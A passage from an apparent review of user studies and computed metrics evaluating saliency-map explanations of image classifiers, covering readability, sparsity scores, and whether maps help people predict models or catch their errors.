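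The know-or-guess model gives k ≈ 0.25 for this result, close to the 0.22 for Guided Grad-CAM in the original study. The tasks were too different for these figures to show which map is easier to read. Samuel's participants could see the photograph, and they had to tell apart four of the network's candidate classes for it. They may also have picked whichever map best covered the animal, which would usually be a good way to find the true class.

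Samuel and colleagues also showed people maps for several photographs of the same bird species and asked whether the maps focused on the same parts. Grad-CAM, which was the best method for picking out a class, was rated the least consistent of the nine. Its average rating was 3.22 out of 5, against 4.51 for the most consistent method.

One medical study, *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2022), does include Guided Grad-CAM. It asked six neurosurgeons, five of them still in training, to rate maps from 16 methods. The maps explained a network that graded brain tumours from four kinds of MRI image of the same brain. The surgeons rated plausibility, meaning how closely the highlighted areas matched their own clinical judgment. On a scale from 0 to 1, Guided Backpropagation averaged 0.6, Guided Grad-CAM 0.1 and Grad-CAM 0.0.

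This reverses the order that Selvaraju and colleagues found for the two guided variants, perhaps partly because Grad-CAM is poorly suited to this kind of network. It uses a layer in which the network has already mixed the four kinds of image, so Jin and colleagues had to copy one heatmap onto all four. The surgeons wanted a map to favour the kind of image that matters most for the diagnosis, and one described spending 90% of the reading time on a single kind.

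Multiplication could then have passed Grad-CAM's faults on to Guided Grad-CAM, but this can't fully explain the gap in the surgeons' ratings. Over the full test set, 37% of the total value in the Guided Grad-CAM maps fell inside the annotated tumour features, compared with 34% for Guided Backpropagation, so the two methods are about equally plausible by that measure. The surgeons rated only two scans, one that the network had graded correctly and one that it had graded incorrectly, and the gap may be peculiar to those scans. They also hardly agreed with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.16 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

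Jin and colleagues noticed that the doctors tended to assume a heatmap was completely faithful to the network, and then accepted or rejected the network's suggestion according to how plausible the map looked. Plausibility can therefore affect trust, as Chattopadhyay and colleagues supposed, but it did little to help these doctors decide when to trust the network. For all 16 methods, scores for how well the maps matched the tumour overlapped heavily between correct and incorrect predictions.

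## What makes a map readable, and how can readability be scored?

The votes for Grad-CAM++ and the surgeons' ratings measured plausibility, so they don't show which maps are easiest to read. Researchers score readability either by asking people or by computing a number from the map's values. Both approaches depend on ideas about what a readable map looks like.

### What judges look for

Six criteria come up repeatedly when researchers compare maps by eye.

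| Criterion | What a judge checks |
|---|---|
| Separation of classes | Do the maps for "cat" and "dog" differ, and does each mark the right animal? |
| Fine detail | Can the viewer tell whether the map marks an eye or the whole head? |
| Little scattered noise | Are there stray bright pixels that don't form any shape? |
| Few marked regions | Can the viewer count the marked areas at a glance? |
| Visible image content | Can the viewer still recognise what lies under the colours? |
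| Similar maps for similar images | Does the map stay much the same after a tiny change to the photograph? |

These criteria often conflict. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) illustrates class separation with heatmaps of a handwritten 3. One heatmap highlights the whole digit and is easy to read, but an 8 contains the same strokes, so the heatmap doesn't explain why the network classified the digit as a 3 rather than an 8. A better heatmap marks the horizontal bar and the gap on the left where an 8 would have a stroke. A viewer who isn't expecting this could easily mistake the marked gap for noise.

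Saliency maps that show fine detail also tend to show noise. A pixel-level map can show both a cat's whiskers and speckle, and blurring it removes both, while Grad-CAM's grid is too coarse to show either. Guided Backpropagation partly avoids this trade-off, and *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review of the properties people want from explanations, cites it as an example of visual clarity. But Guided Backpropagation distinguishes poorly between classes, so a judge who saw only one map per photograph would overrate it.

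Stable maps can still be uninformative. *EvalAttAI* (2023) notes that consistent maps may be helpful in many applications but don't show how important the marked pixels are to the model. A program that produced the same grey square for every photograph would be perfectly stable, but its maps would not show which pixels mattered. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, describe a method with a "temperature" setting that controls how evenly it spreads importance over the pixels. Raising the temperature made the maps steadily less noisy, but above about 3 they matched the objects' outlines less well, because all pixels were approaching the same value.

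Keeping the photograph visible can make the map harder to read. Contour lines cover less of the photograph than a heatmap, but Zhao and colleagues' participants reported slightly more mental effort with contours than with heatmaps (5.60 versus 4.97 on a standard workload questionnaire).

### How to collect opinions

The simplest method is to show people two or more maps of the same photograph side by side and ask them to pick the best. This can reveal small differences, because viewers don't have to remember one map while judging another. Mohseni and Ragan (2018), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*, expect people to choose the explanation that best fits their own logic and background knowledge. The choice would then test plausibility, unless the question directs viewers to judge something else. The result also applies only to the maps shown,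 so if all of them are unreadable, one still wins unless viewers can answer "none".

Ranking extends the same idea to more methods, with the same weakness. It also doesn't show how far apart the methods are, since first and second place may be nearly tied or widely separated. Kares and colleagues cite a study in which participants ranked Grad-CAM above LIME, a method that hides patches of the photograph to estimate how much each one matters. When Kares and colleagues gave separate groups a satisfaction questionnaire, the averages were almost equal, at 3.98 out of 5 for Grad-CAM, 3.91 for Guided Backpropagation and 3.87 for LIME. The two results are compatible, because people may prefer one map when they can compare, yet be equally satisfied with either when they see only one.

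A single rating question, such as "How clear is this map, from 1 to 10?", can in principle show that every method is poor. But some people rate everything highly, and a 5 might mean that the map was noisy, hid the photograph or marked the wrong animal.

Questionnaires with several items try to average out the quirks of any one question. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, developed a widely known one, the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. People indicate on a five-point scale how far they agree that an explanation:

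1. helps them understand how the system works
2. is satisfying
3. has sufficient detail
4. seems complete
5. tells them how to use the system
6. is useful to their goals
7. shows them how accurate the system is
8. lets them judge when to trust the system and when not to.

People who agree with one item on the scale tend to agree with the others. Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as this consistency increases, was 0.86. The evidence that the scale distinguishes good explanations from bad ones is weaker. Eight volunteers rated good and deliberately bad explanations of cruise control, hurricane forecasts and phone navigation. The good explanations averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference that fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The highest possible total for eight items scored from 1 to 5 is 40, so the volunteers can't have used the final scale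 in its standard form.

For saliency maps, the larger problem is that the scale measures whether people feel they understand the system. No item covers what the map marks or whether the viewer could see it clearly. The draft included an item about irrelevant details, the closest thing to a question about noise, but Hoffman and colleagues dropped it because many of the researchers who reviewed the draft found it confusing. A noisy map and a clear map that explains the wrong thing could therefore get the same low score.

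The scale is still used, for example in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025). According to *Position* (2020), a short paper on measuring explanations, such questionnaires work for a few explanations, but large-scale evaluation needs better ways to judge the explanations themselves.

A timed task measures ease of reading more directly. In *SketchXplain*, Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) generate line drawings to explain a network's output. They tested whether people under time pressure could work out the label from an explanation, and they report that people interpreted the drawings faster than saliency maps. Another direct test would be to have several viewers outline what a map marks and measure how closely their outlines agree.

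### What sways people's judgments

In *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021) compared ratings with masks that people had drawn. For each photograph, ten Amazon Mechanical Turk workers circled the areas that best explained the object. The researchers combined the ten drawings into one mask, giving more weight to areas that more workers had chosen. They also trimmed each mask to the object's exact outline to exclude the background, such as the snow around a husky.

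They then made Grad-CAM maps for 100 photographs of cats and dogs, using VGG-19, a network similar to VGG-16. A separate group of 200 workers rated "how good" the AI was at explaining the object, from 1 to 10. The researchers scored each map by its average pixel-by-pixel difference from the drawn mask, and again by its difference from a plain outline that gave every part of the object equal weight.

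The ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with the scores from the drawn masks and 0.27 with the scores from the plain outlines. People evidently care which part of the animal a map marks, and the workers who drew the masks tended to choose faces. But a correlation of 0.43 means agreement with the drawn masks accounts for only about 18% of the variation in ratings.

Some of the rest came from the way people rate. No worker gave any map less than 3, although several maps matched both kinds of mask poorly. Most of these maps marked only one animal in a photograph of several. Workers also rated LIME's maps lower than Grad-CAM's, and the drawn masks didn't explain the difference. The researchers suspect a bias towards a certain look, because LIME's maps are made of chunky patches while Grad-CAM's are smooth.

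The workers also penalized maps more for missing part of the object than for including background. Mohseni and colleagues infer this from the slopes of two regression lines (−0.31 for missing object pixels and −0.12 for extra background). The slopes alone are weak evidence, because a slope also depends on how much the errors vary. But Zhao and colleagues found the same preference in a study that sorted the maps by type of error beforehand.

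Zhao and colleagues recruited 90 people, 49 of them online and 41 of them college students. Each person saw maps in only one of three drawing styles (heatmap, contour lines or mask). In each of 60 trials, participants saw one photograph with nine versions of the same map, drawn with different settings such as a higher or lower threshold, and had to select every version that faithfully captured the object. The researchers deliberately chose imperfect maps. A third covered the object and much else, a third covered only part of the object, and a third partly overlapped it.

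Participants accepted an average of 3.59 out of nine versions when the map covered too much, but only 2.41 when it covered too little. Any comparison based on opinions therefore favors a method that highlights a large area over one that marks a small decisive feature, even if the network used only that feature.

The drawing style mattered mainly when a map overlapped well with the object. On an overlap scale from 0 to 1, each increase of 0.1 led people to accept about 0.85 more versions with contours and 0.80 more with heatmaps, but only 0.44 more with masks. Zhao and colleagues think people discount the faint parts of a heatmap, which they can't do with a mask because everything it shows looks equally important.

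However, the number of accepted versions depends on more than readability. Many heatmap settings produce similar pictures, so someone who accepts one heatmap may accept several more, while moving the threshold of a mask can change its shape completely. The study also used only Grad-CAM, and its question about the object measures plausibility as well as readability.

### Computing a score from the map

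Computed scores avoid these biases and take very little time or money. The most common ones measure how concentrated a map is, on the assumption that a map is easier to understand when fewer pixels are marked.

*Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) uses entropy. Let mᵢ be the map's value at pixel *i*. Dividing its absolute value by the total gives that pixel's share, and the entropy H follows from the shares:

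pᵢ = |mᵢ| / Σⱼ|mⱼ|, H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is zero if one pixel has the whole total. It is highest, at ln d, if all *d* pixels have equal shares.

*Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) uses the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of income. With the absolute values sorted from smallest, v₁, to largest, v_d, the index is

G = 1 − 2 Σₖ (vₖ / Σⱼvⱼ) × (d − k + 0.5)/d

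It is 0 for a uniform map and close to 1 if a few pixels hold nearly everything.

Another measure is compressed file size. A program saves the map as an image, for example in JPEG format, and compares the file's size with that of the raw data. Irregular areas take up more space than smooth ones. Zhang and colleagues use a measure based on JPEG XL, a newer format, as one of their stand-ins for visual complexity.

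Three made-up maps of 16 pixels show how these scores behave:

```
Block         Scattered     Uniform

0 0 0 0       0 0 1 0       1 1 1 1
0 1 1 0       1 0 0 0       1 1 1 1
0 1 1 0       0 0 1 0       1 1 1 1
0 0 0 0       1 0 0 0       1 1 1 1
```

JPEG is too complicated to work through by hand, so the table uses a toy compressor that reads the grid row by row and stores each run of equal values once.

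| | Block | Scattered | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (lower is more concentrated) | 1.39 | 1.39 | 2.77 |
| Gini index (higher is more concentrated) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Runs to store (fewer is a smaller file) | 5 | 9 | 1 |

Each bright pixel in the block has a share of 1/4, so the entropy is ln 4, or 1.39. In the Gini formula, the four bright pixels come last in the sorted list, so the sum is 1/4 × (3.5 + 2.5 + 1.5 + 0.5)/16 = 0.125 and G = 0.75.

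The scattered map has the same entropy and Gini index as the block, because neither formula uses the pixels' positions. The toy file size does separate them, but the uniform map, which marks nothing in particular, gets the best score. Myana and colleagues point out that scrambling the pixels of a full-sized map into random specks also leaves its entropy and Gini index unchanged. They add that file size can't distinguish noise from legitimate detail, since a map with sharp outlines may compress worse than a blurred one.

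A sparse map can therefore be hard to read because its few bright pixels are scattered. A map can also be sparse because it leaves things out. *GANMEX* (2020) found high Gini scores for a version of Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph. The researchers suspected that the maps were sparse partly because they wrongly hid some key features.

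Despite this, *H-Sets* (2026) treats the Gini index as a measure of comprehensibility, and *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) describes sparser maps as more "human-friendly". The 2022 review, however, notes that entropy is convenient to compute but may not match how people think of complexity.

The figures from Kares and colleagues suggest that entropy often doesn't match how simple a map looks. The average entropy was 9.30 for Guided Backpropagation and 10.49 for Grad-CAM. Raising *e* to the power of the entropy gives an equivalent number of equally bright pixels, so a block of four equally bright pixels on a blank map scores 4. If the maps had the standard 224 by 224 pixels, Guided Backpropagation's were as concentrated as about 11,000 equal pixels and Grad-CAM's as about 36,000, out of 50,176. By this measure, Guided Backpropagation's line drawing is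 much simpler than Grad-CAM's blob, though a viewer who counts shapes instead of pixels would probably say the opposite.

It can even be unclear whether a higher score is better. Kares and colleagues treat lower sparseness as better, so they rank Grad-CAM (0.43) ahead of Guided Backpropagation (0.81). But their score seems to be a Gini index, on which a higher value means a more concentrated map, and their entropy figures support that reading.

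A measure of scattered noise has to take position into account. Myana and colleagues use one from image processing that compares each pixel with its eight neighbours in a way that cancels out flat areas and steady slopes, then averages the squares of what remains. On the made-up maps, it gives 0.03 for the block, 0.22 for the scattered map and 0 for the uniform one.

On real maps, this noise measure and the concentration measures can give conflicting results. For one network, SmoothGrad's maps had a lower Gini index than those of Integrated Gradients (0.60 against 0.70) and larger JPEG files, yet they scored as much cleaner on the noise measure. The comparison is only suggestive, because the noise measure depends on the scale of the values. Dividing every value in a map by ten makes its measured noise a hundred times smaller, but the map looks the same once it is rescaled for display.

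Zhao and colleagues compared people's judgments with one computed score, the entropy of a map's brightness levels. This entropy is low if the map has only a few distinct levels, and it differs from the entropy of pixel shares. People were less likely to accept high-entropy maps drawn as contours or masks, perhaps because simple maps are easier to match to an object. But a map with few levels also looks much the same at every threshold, so a participant who accepted one of the nine versions had little reason to reject the others.

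## Does seeing the map help people predict the model?

Prediction tests measure whether saliency maps teach people how a network behaves. People study some of a network's outputs, with or without maps, and then predict its outputs on other images. If the maps convey how the network works, the people who saw them should predict better.

Experimenters score each prediction against the network's own output, so they don't need an ideal map for comparison. This works even when the network is wrong. With the snow classifier, a participant scores a point by predicting "wolf" for a husky in snow.

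*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two prediction tasks. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for an input. In counterfactual simulation, they see the model's output for one input, then predict its output for an altered copy, such as a photograph with one part covered.

### What a fair test needs

A map that is visible during the test can reveal the model's prediction. Colin and colleagues imagine a map that encodes the predicted class, which would let participants score 100% without learning anything about how the classifier works. In their experiments, the researchers therefore showed participants maps only while they were studying.

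The test also needs many cases where the network is wrong, because people tend to assume that it will answer as they would. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*, asked people which of two labels a network had given to a photograph. Without explanations, participants were right 85% of the time when the network was correct and 33% of the time when it was wrong. With example photographs and saliency maps, the figures were 79% and 44%. Overall accuracy rose from 49.8% to 55.0% because two-thirds of the cases were network errors. If the network had been correct in every case, the same explanations would have appeared to make people's predictions less accurate.

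Some participants must see the network's outputs without maps, because people can learn a lot from the outputs alone. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) asked people to predict the exact answers a system would give to questions about photographs. Participants were right 21% of the time with no practice, and 51% of the time if they had first seen the system's answers for 50 practice photographs. Adding Grad-CAM maps made no significant difference. When the researchers tried the task, they found it easy to "hallucinate patterns" in the explanations.

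### Huskies, leaves and foxes

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk for three prediction tests. They analysed the answers of the 723 who passed a practice round, a quiz on the instructions and some easy questions that checked their attention. Each test used a different pair of classes:

- *Husky and wolf.* The classifier relied on the background, much like the snow classifier.
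- *Leaves.* The classifier sorted leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by overall shape. The useful clues seemed to be in the veins and the leaf's edge.
- *Kit fox and red fox.* A standard network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, often confuses these two species.

In the husky and fox tests, half the outputs participants saw were wrong, so someone who always named the right animal would score 50%.

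Each participant went through three sessions. In each one, they studied five photographs with the classifier's outputs and then, without maps, predicted its outputs for seven new photographs. The first five photographs stayed available, so the task didn't depend much on memory.

For each pair of classes, six groups of about 30 people studied maps from six attribution methods. A baseline group saw only the photographs and outputs. A control group saw maps from a program that marks eye-catching parts of a photograph without using the classifier. If heatmaps helped only by making people pay more attention, the control group would improve too.

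The researchers' score, Utility-K, compares a group's accuracy after K studied photographs with the baseline group's:

Utility-K = (accuracy after K photographs with maps) / (accuracy after K photographs without maps)

After two sessions of the husky test, K is 10. Colin and colleagues report that the Grad-CAM group was then right 85.7% of the time and the baseline group 66.2%, so Utility-10 is 85.7/66.2 = 1.29. A score above 1 means the maps helped. The overall Utility score, which combines the three sessions, is 1.34 for Grad-CAM, from average accuracies of 82.5% and 61.6%.

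The table gives the overall scores. An asterisk marks those significantly better than the baseline.

| | Husky and wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

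Maps helped people predict the model on the huskies and somewhat on the leaves, but no method beat the baseline on the foxes. The control maps didn't help on any test, so the gains came from what the real maps showed.

Utility scores from different tests aren't directly comparable, because the best possible score depends on the baseline. The leaf baseline was 75% accurate, so even perfect predictions would have scored only 1.33, just below Grad-CAM's score on the huskies. Grad-CAM raised accuracy by 21 percentage points on the huskies and 7 on the leaves.

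The plain gradient was one of the two worst methods on the huskies, yet it tied for best on the leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that this is due to the size of the evidence. When a classifier uses a large patch of background, the plain gradient breaks the patch into specks that are hard to interpret. Leaf veins are thin, so the plain gradient suits them, while Grad-CAM's grid is too coarse. This explanation is plausible, but the two methods differed by only about two percentage points on the leaves, which could easily be chance with 30 people per group.

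SmoothGrad is the only method with a significant gain on both tests, and the researchers call it the most useful. But Grad-CAM has a higher average across the two tests, 1.22 against about 1.17. A developer who wants to know whether a classifier relies on the background would do better with Grad-CAM.

None of the six methods was a guided variant, so the study doesn't show whether Guided Grad-CAM's fine lines would help people identify the important leaf veins or mislead them.

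### Why did the maps fail on the foxes?

The fox result fits other evidence. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) showed people ImageNet photographs that a network had misclassified and asked them to pick the network's wrong label from five options. Maps lowered accuracy from 81% to 73% in one experiment and from 73% to 63% in another. Participants saw maps from three methods at once, including Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, so the result can't be attributed to any one of them. They also had no practice phase to learn how the network behaves. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of 68 user studies of saliency maps, found that maps sometimes helped but more often made no difference.

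Colin and colleagues tested three explanations for the failure, one of which was that the fox maps were unfaithful. They scored every method with the deletion metric, which tests faithfulness by removing pixels. Methods with higher scores didn't have higher Utility, and if anything, theirs tended to be lower. Two similar metrics predicted Utility no better.

This doesn't show that faithfulness is unimportant to users, because the deletion metric may measure it badly and the six methods also differ in how their maps look. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided both problems by changing only the accuracy of the maps. The researchers showed 200 people wavy line graphs, each with a heatmap that supposedly marked the stretch an AI had used to choose between two classes. They had actually written the rule themselves, without an AI, so they knew exactly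 which stretch was correct and could shift the heatmap away from it.

After 20 practice graphs with feedback, participants predicted the class of 20 more. Those whose heatmaps fully overlapped the correct stretch were right 69% of the time, compared with 63% for those with 85% overlap, 54% for 70% and 53% for 55%. Guessing would give 50%. The drop from 69% to 63% could be chance, but accuracy at 70% and 55% overlap was clearly lower than with fully correct heatmaps. The study had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show whether a misplaced map is worse than none.

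Colin and colleagues next tested whether the fox maps failed because they were too complicated, measuring complexity by compressed file size. The fox maps were no more complicated than the others, so complexity can't explain why they failed. On the huskies, methods with simpler maps scored clearly higher, but on the leaves the pattern was inconclusive.

The last explanation was that the marked regions looked too similar in the two classes. For each method, the researchers cut out the patches that its maps ranked highest and measured how alike the two classes' patches looked, using a program whose scores match human judgments of similarity fairly well. Across the six methods, similarity ranged from 0.24 to 0.31 on the huskies, 0.28 to 0.44 on the leaves and 0.38 to 0.41 on the foxes. The maps tended to help less when the patches were more alike, with a correlation of about −0.75 across the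 18 pairs of scores.

This correlation is the strongest of the three, but it comes from only three pairs of classes, and the foxes may be unusual in other ways. Integrated Gradients maps significantly improved people's predictions on the leaves, even though their similarity score there, 0.41, was as high as any method's on the foxes. This result from Colin and colleagues' own data is a counterexample to their suggestion that maps might stop helping above a certain level of similarity.

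### Showing where without showing what

Colin and colleagues conclude that saliency maps show *where* in an image a classifier's evidence is, but not *what* that evidence is. If a map marks a fox's ear, the classifier might be responding to the ear's length, its pointed tip, its colour or the texture of its fur. Each possibility leads to different predictions about how the classifier will label other images of foxes.

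For the husky classifier, a map showing which region mattered was nearly enough for a viewer to guess the rule, because the marked background was visibly snow in one photograph and grass in another. The difference between two foxes' ears is less obvious, so the rule is harder to guess from a map that marks them.

In the study by Baer and colleagues, a peak in the stretch marked by the heatmap meant class A, and a valley meant class B. Even with this simple rule and fully correct heatmaps, only 23 of 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the outputs correctly, and many of the others stayed near chance. Only 12 of the 23 successful participants could describe the rule, though some of the rest may have learned it without being able to put it into words. When asked what the AI was using, a few people described only the heatmap, not the line under it.

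The missing "what" doesn't seem to be the whole problem, because an explanation that supplies it still did poorly on the foxes. *CRAFT* (2022) tested such a method on the same three pairs of classes. The method finds visual patterns that recur inside a network, illustrates each with cropped photographs, and marks where each appears in a new photograph. It scored 1.53 on the huskies, well above Grad-CAM, and 1.15 on the leaves, but only 0.87 on the foxes, below every attribution method in the table.

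CRAFT's examples may have been too vague to show what separates two similar foxes. Or the network's errors on foxes may not follow any rule that a person could learn from 15 photographs, in which case no explanation of this kind would help. The husky result supports the idea that people need to know what the network detects as well as where, but the fox failure remains unexplained.

### Naming features without predicting outputs

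People can learn something from saliency maps and still be unable to use it. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in a photograph. For each of 14 test photographs, participants could study 12 similar ones with the network's results. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps for those examples. The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the class score backwards through the network, layer by layer, to the individual pixels.

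Participants with maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without. The difference is just significant (p = 0.045) but amounts to less than one extra correct answer out of 14. Both groups would have done better by always answering "yes", which would have scored 71% because the network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, including 4 where it was mistaken. Participants had no way of knowing this.

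Like Yang and colleagues' participants, these participants overestimated how often the network would be right. Across both groups, their predictions were correct for 79% of the photographs in which the network correctly found the animal, but for only 47% of those in which it reported an animal that wasn't there and 37% of those in which it missed one.

The maps had a much larger effect on what people said about the network. Before each prediction, participants listed features they thought the network was sensitive to. Alqaraawi and colleagues sorted these into features a map could mark on or near the animal, such as ears, legs or a saddle, and general properties, such as lighting, blur or background. Features that a map could mark made up 84% of those named by participants with maps and 55% of those named by participants without.

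This shows that people notice what a map marks and believe it matters, but not that they were right, because the researchers didn't check which features the network used. The maps may even have distracted people from real causes. If low contrast makes the network miss a horse, no particular pixel is responsible, so a map has nothing to highlight.

Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest two more reasons why naming a feature isn't enough to predict an output. A map doesn't show how far the score would fall without the feature. It also does little to explain why the model missed an animal, because it marks evidence that is present and the miss may be due to evidence that is absent.

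### Predicting what happens when part of a photograph is covered

A single map also can't show how pieces of evidence combine. Suppose two networks both use a bird's head and wing to recognise it. The table gives made-up values for their confidence when parts of the photograph are covered.

| Visible parts | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Head and wing | 95% | 95% |
| Head only | 90% | 30% |
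| Wing only | 90% | 30% |
| Neither | 5% | 5% |

Network A needs only the head or the wing, while network B needs both. A map that shows the two parts as equally bright could describe either network, so it doesn't help a viewer predict what happens when the wing is covered.

*One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduces structured attention graphs to show these combinations. A program divides a photograph into 49 patches and searches for small sets that preserve at least 90% of the network's original confidence. The graph shows up to three such sets. Below each one, it shows what remains after removing one patch at a time, and the network's confidence in each case.

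In a study of structured attention graphs, 60 engineering students answered ten questions. Each question showed two versions of a photograph with different parts covered and asked which one the network would classify with more confidence. Students had one of three explanations: a structured attention graph, a Grad-CAM map or a map from I-GOS, a method that finds important regions by optimisation. Guessing would give an average of 5 correct answers. Students averaged 8.6 with the graphs, 5.4 with I-GOS and 5.3 with Grad-CAM.

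Grad-CAM maps therefore left people close to guessing on this task, although they had helped people predict the husky classifier. The two tasks are very different. Colin and colleagues tested whether people could learn a general rule and apply it to new photographs, whereas Shitole and colleagues tested counterfactual simulation on a photograph that participants could already see with its explanation.

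Their task also suited the graphs unusually well. A structured attention graph lists the network's confidence for several partly covered versions of a photograph, and the questions were about other partly covered versions of the same photograph. Students could also click on an answer to highlight the parts of the graph that overlapped with it. When the researchers removed this feature for a new group of students, scores fell significantly but were still significantly higher than with either kind of map. Students took longer with the graphs than with the maps, and even longer without the highlighting.

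## Does seeing the map help people notice the model's mistakes?

A doctor who uses a classifier has to decide whether to believe its answer. This is a separate skill from predicting the answer, which the doctor rarely needs to do because it is already on the screen. A persuasive map can make the decision harder. For example, if the classifier labels a husky "wolf" and the map marks the muzzle and ears, the answer looks well supported because a husky's muzzle and ears look like a wolf's.

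In an error-detection test, people see an image, the model's answer and usually a map, and decide whether the answer is right. Experimenters check these decisions against the image's true label. They need to measure separately how many correct answers people accept and how many wrong ones they reject, because overall accuracy can hide the difference. If a model is right 90% of the time, someone who accepts every answer scores 90% without catching any mistakes.

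### Judging one answer or choosing among four

*HIVE* reports 19 studies, with 50 Mechanical Turk workers each, using two tasks. In the *agreement* task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct. In the *distinction* task, they saw explanations for four candidate classes of the same photograph and picked the correct class.

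The researchers hid the class names so participants had to use the explanations instead of their own knowledge. For the same reason, many photographs showed birds from 200 species that few people can tell apart.

Besides Grad-CAM, the studies covered three networks with built-in explanations. BagNet produces a heatmap for each class and adds up its values to get the class score. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the photograph to patches from training photographs. The table gives the results of the agreement task.

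| | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% |

Participants who saw Grad-CAM maps of birds accepted wrong predictions almost as often as correct ones. If half the predictions had been correct, participants would have judged whether a prediction was right or wrong with 52.6% accuracy, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

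The researchers attribute the high acceptance of wrong predictions to confirmation bias, in which people tend to believe a prediction when they are given an explanation for it. However, the study had no group without explanations, because the class names were hidden and such a group would have had nothing to judge. Some participants may have been inclined to agree anyway. The maps did little to correct that inclination, but the study can't establish whether they caused it.

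Participants are less able to agree by default in the distinction task, because only one of the four options can be right. With Grad-CAM on bird images, they picked the correct class 71.2% of the time when the model's prediction was right but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, which is close to the 25% expected from guessing.

Participants could have reached the first figure without being able to spot errors. The researchers also asked them which of the four classes the model had predicted, and they identified it 69.2% of the time when the model was right and 53.6% of the time when it was wrong. The map for the predicted class therefore seems to stand out somewhat, even when that class is wrong. Someone who always picks the most convincing map will do well when the model is right and badly when it is wrong.

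On ImageNet photographs, the scores were 51.2% for correct predictions and 30.0% for wrong ones. They fell slightly, to 49.2% and 27.2%, when participants could see the object's true name. The researchers suggest that the name led people to favour the map that covered the object best, which may be a poor guide to the correct class.

How well a map covered the object generally didn't explain people's choices. The researchers scored the Grad-CAM maps with three localisation metrics, one of which checks whether the map's brightest point falls inside the object's bounding box. In the agreement task, the scores had almost no correlation with participants' confidence in the predictions, and in the distinction task they had no meaningful relationship with the classes participants chose.

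Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses, such as driving. They rated their understanding of the explanations as fair to good, but lowered their ratings after learning how they had scored.

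### Heatmaps compared with similar photographs

Unlike *HIVE*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, included a group without explanations. They showed 320 lay people a photograph, a classifier's label for it and the classifier's confidence, and asked whether the label was correct. Some participants saw nothing else. Others also saw one of the following:

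- a Grad-CAM map
- a map from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that best preserves the class score
- a heatmap from a program that finds the most conspicuous object and ignores the classifier
- the three most similar training photographs from the class that the classifier had chosen.

Each group had about 30 people for ImageNet and about 30 more for photographs of 120 dog breeds. The table shows how they did on ordinary photographs.

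| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet: correct labels accepted | ImageNet: wrong labels rejected | Dogs: correct labels accepted | Dogs: wrong labels rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6% | 60.8% | 75.1% | 41.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 89.1% | 59.4% | 77.9% | 39.5% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 86.7% | 60.3% | 79.0% | 32.5% |
| Conspicuous object | 83.8% | 60.4% | 71.2% | 46.2% |
| Similar photographs | 89.3% | 63.3% | 79.6% | 33.0% |

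Neither attribution method helped people reject wrong labels. On dog images, each explanation that led people to accept more correct labels also led them to reject fewer wrong ones, so people agreed with the model more often but were no better at telling correct labels from wrong ones.

The study also included photographs altered to make the classifier fail, with changes people would barely notice. Across all the photographs, people's accuracy on ImageNet was 72.6% with Grad-CAM, 72.4% with no explanation and 76.1% with similar photographs, which were significantly better than Grad-CAM. On dogs, people scored 61.7% with no explanation. Accuracy was significantly lower with Extremal Perturbation (56.7%) and similar photographs (57.2%), but the drop to 60.6% with Grad-CAM could be due to chance.

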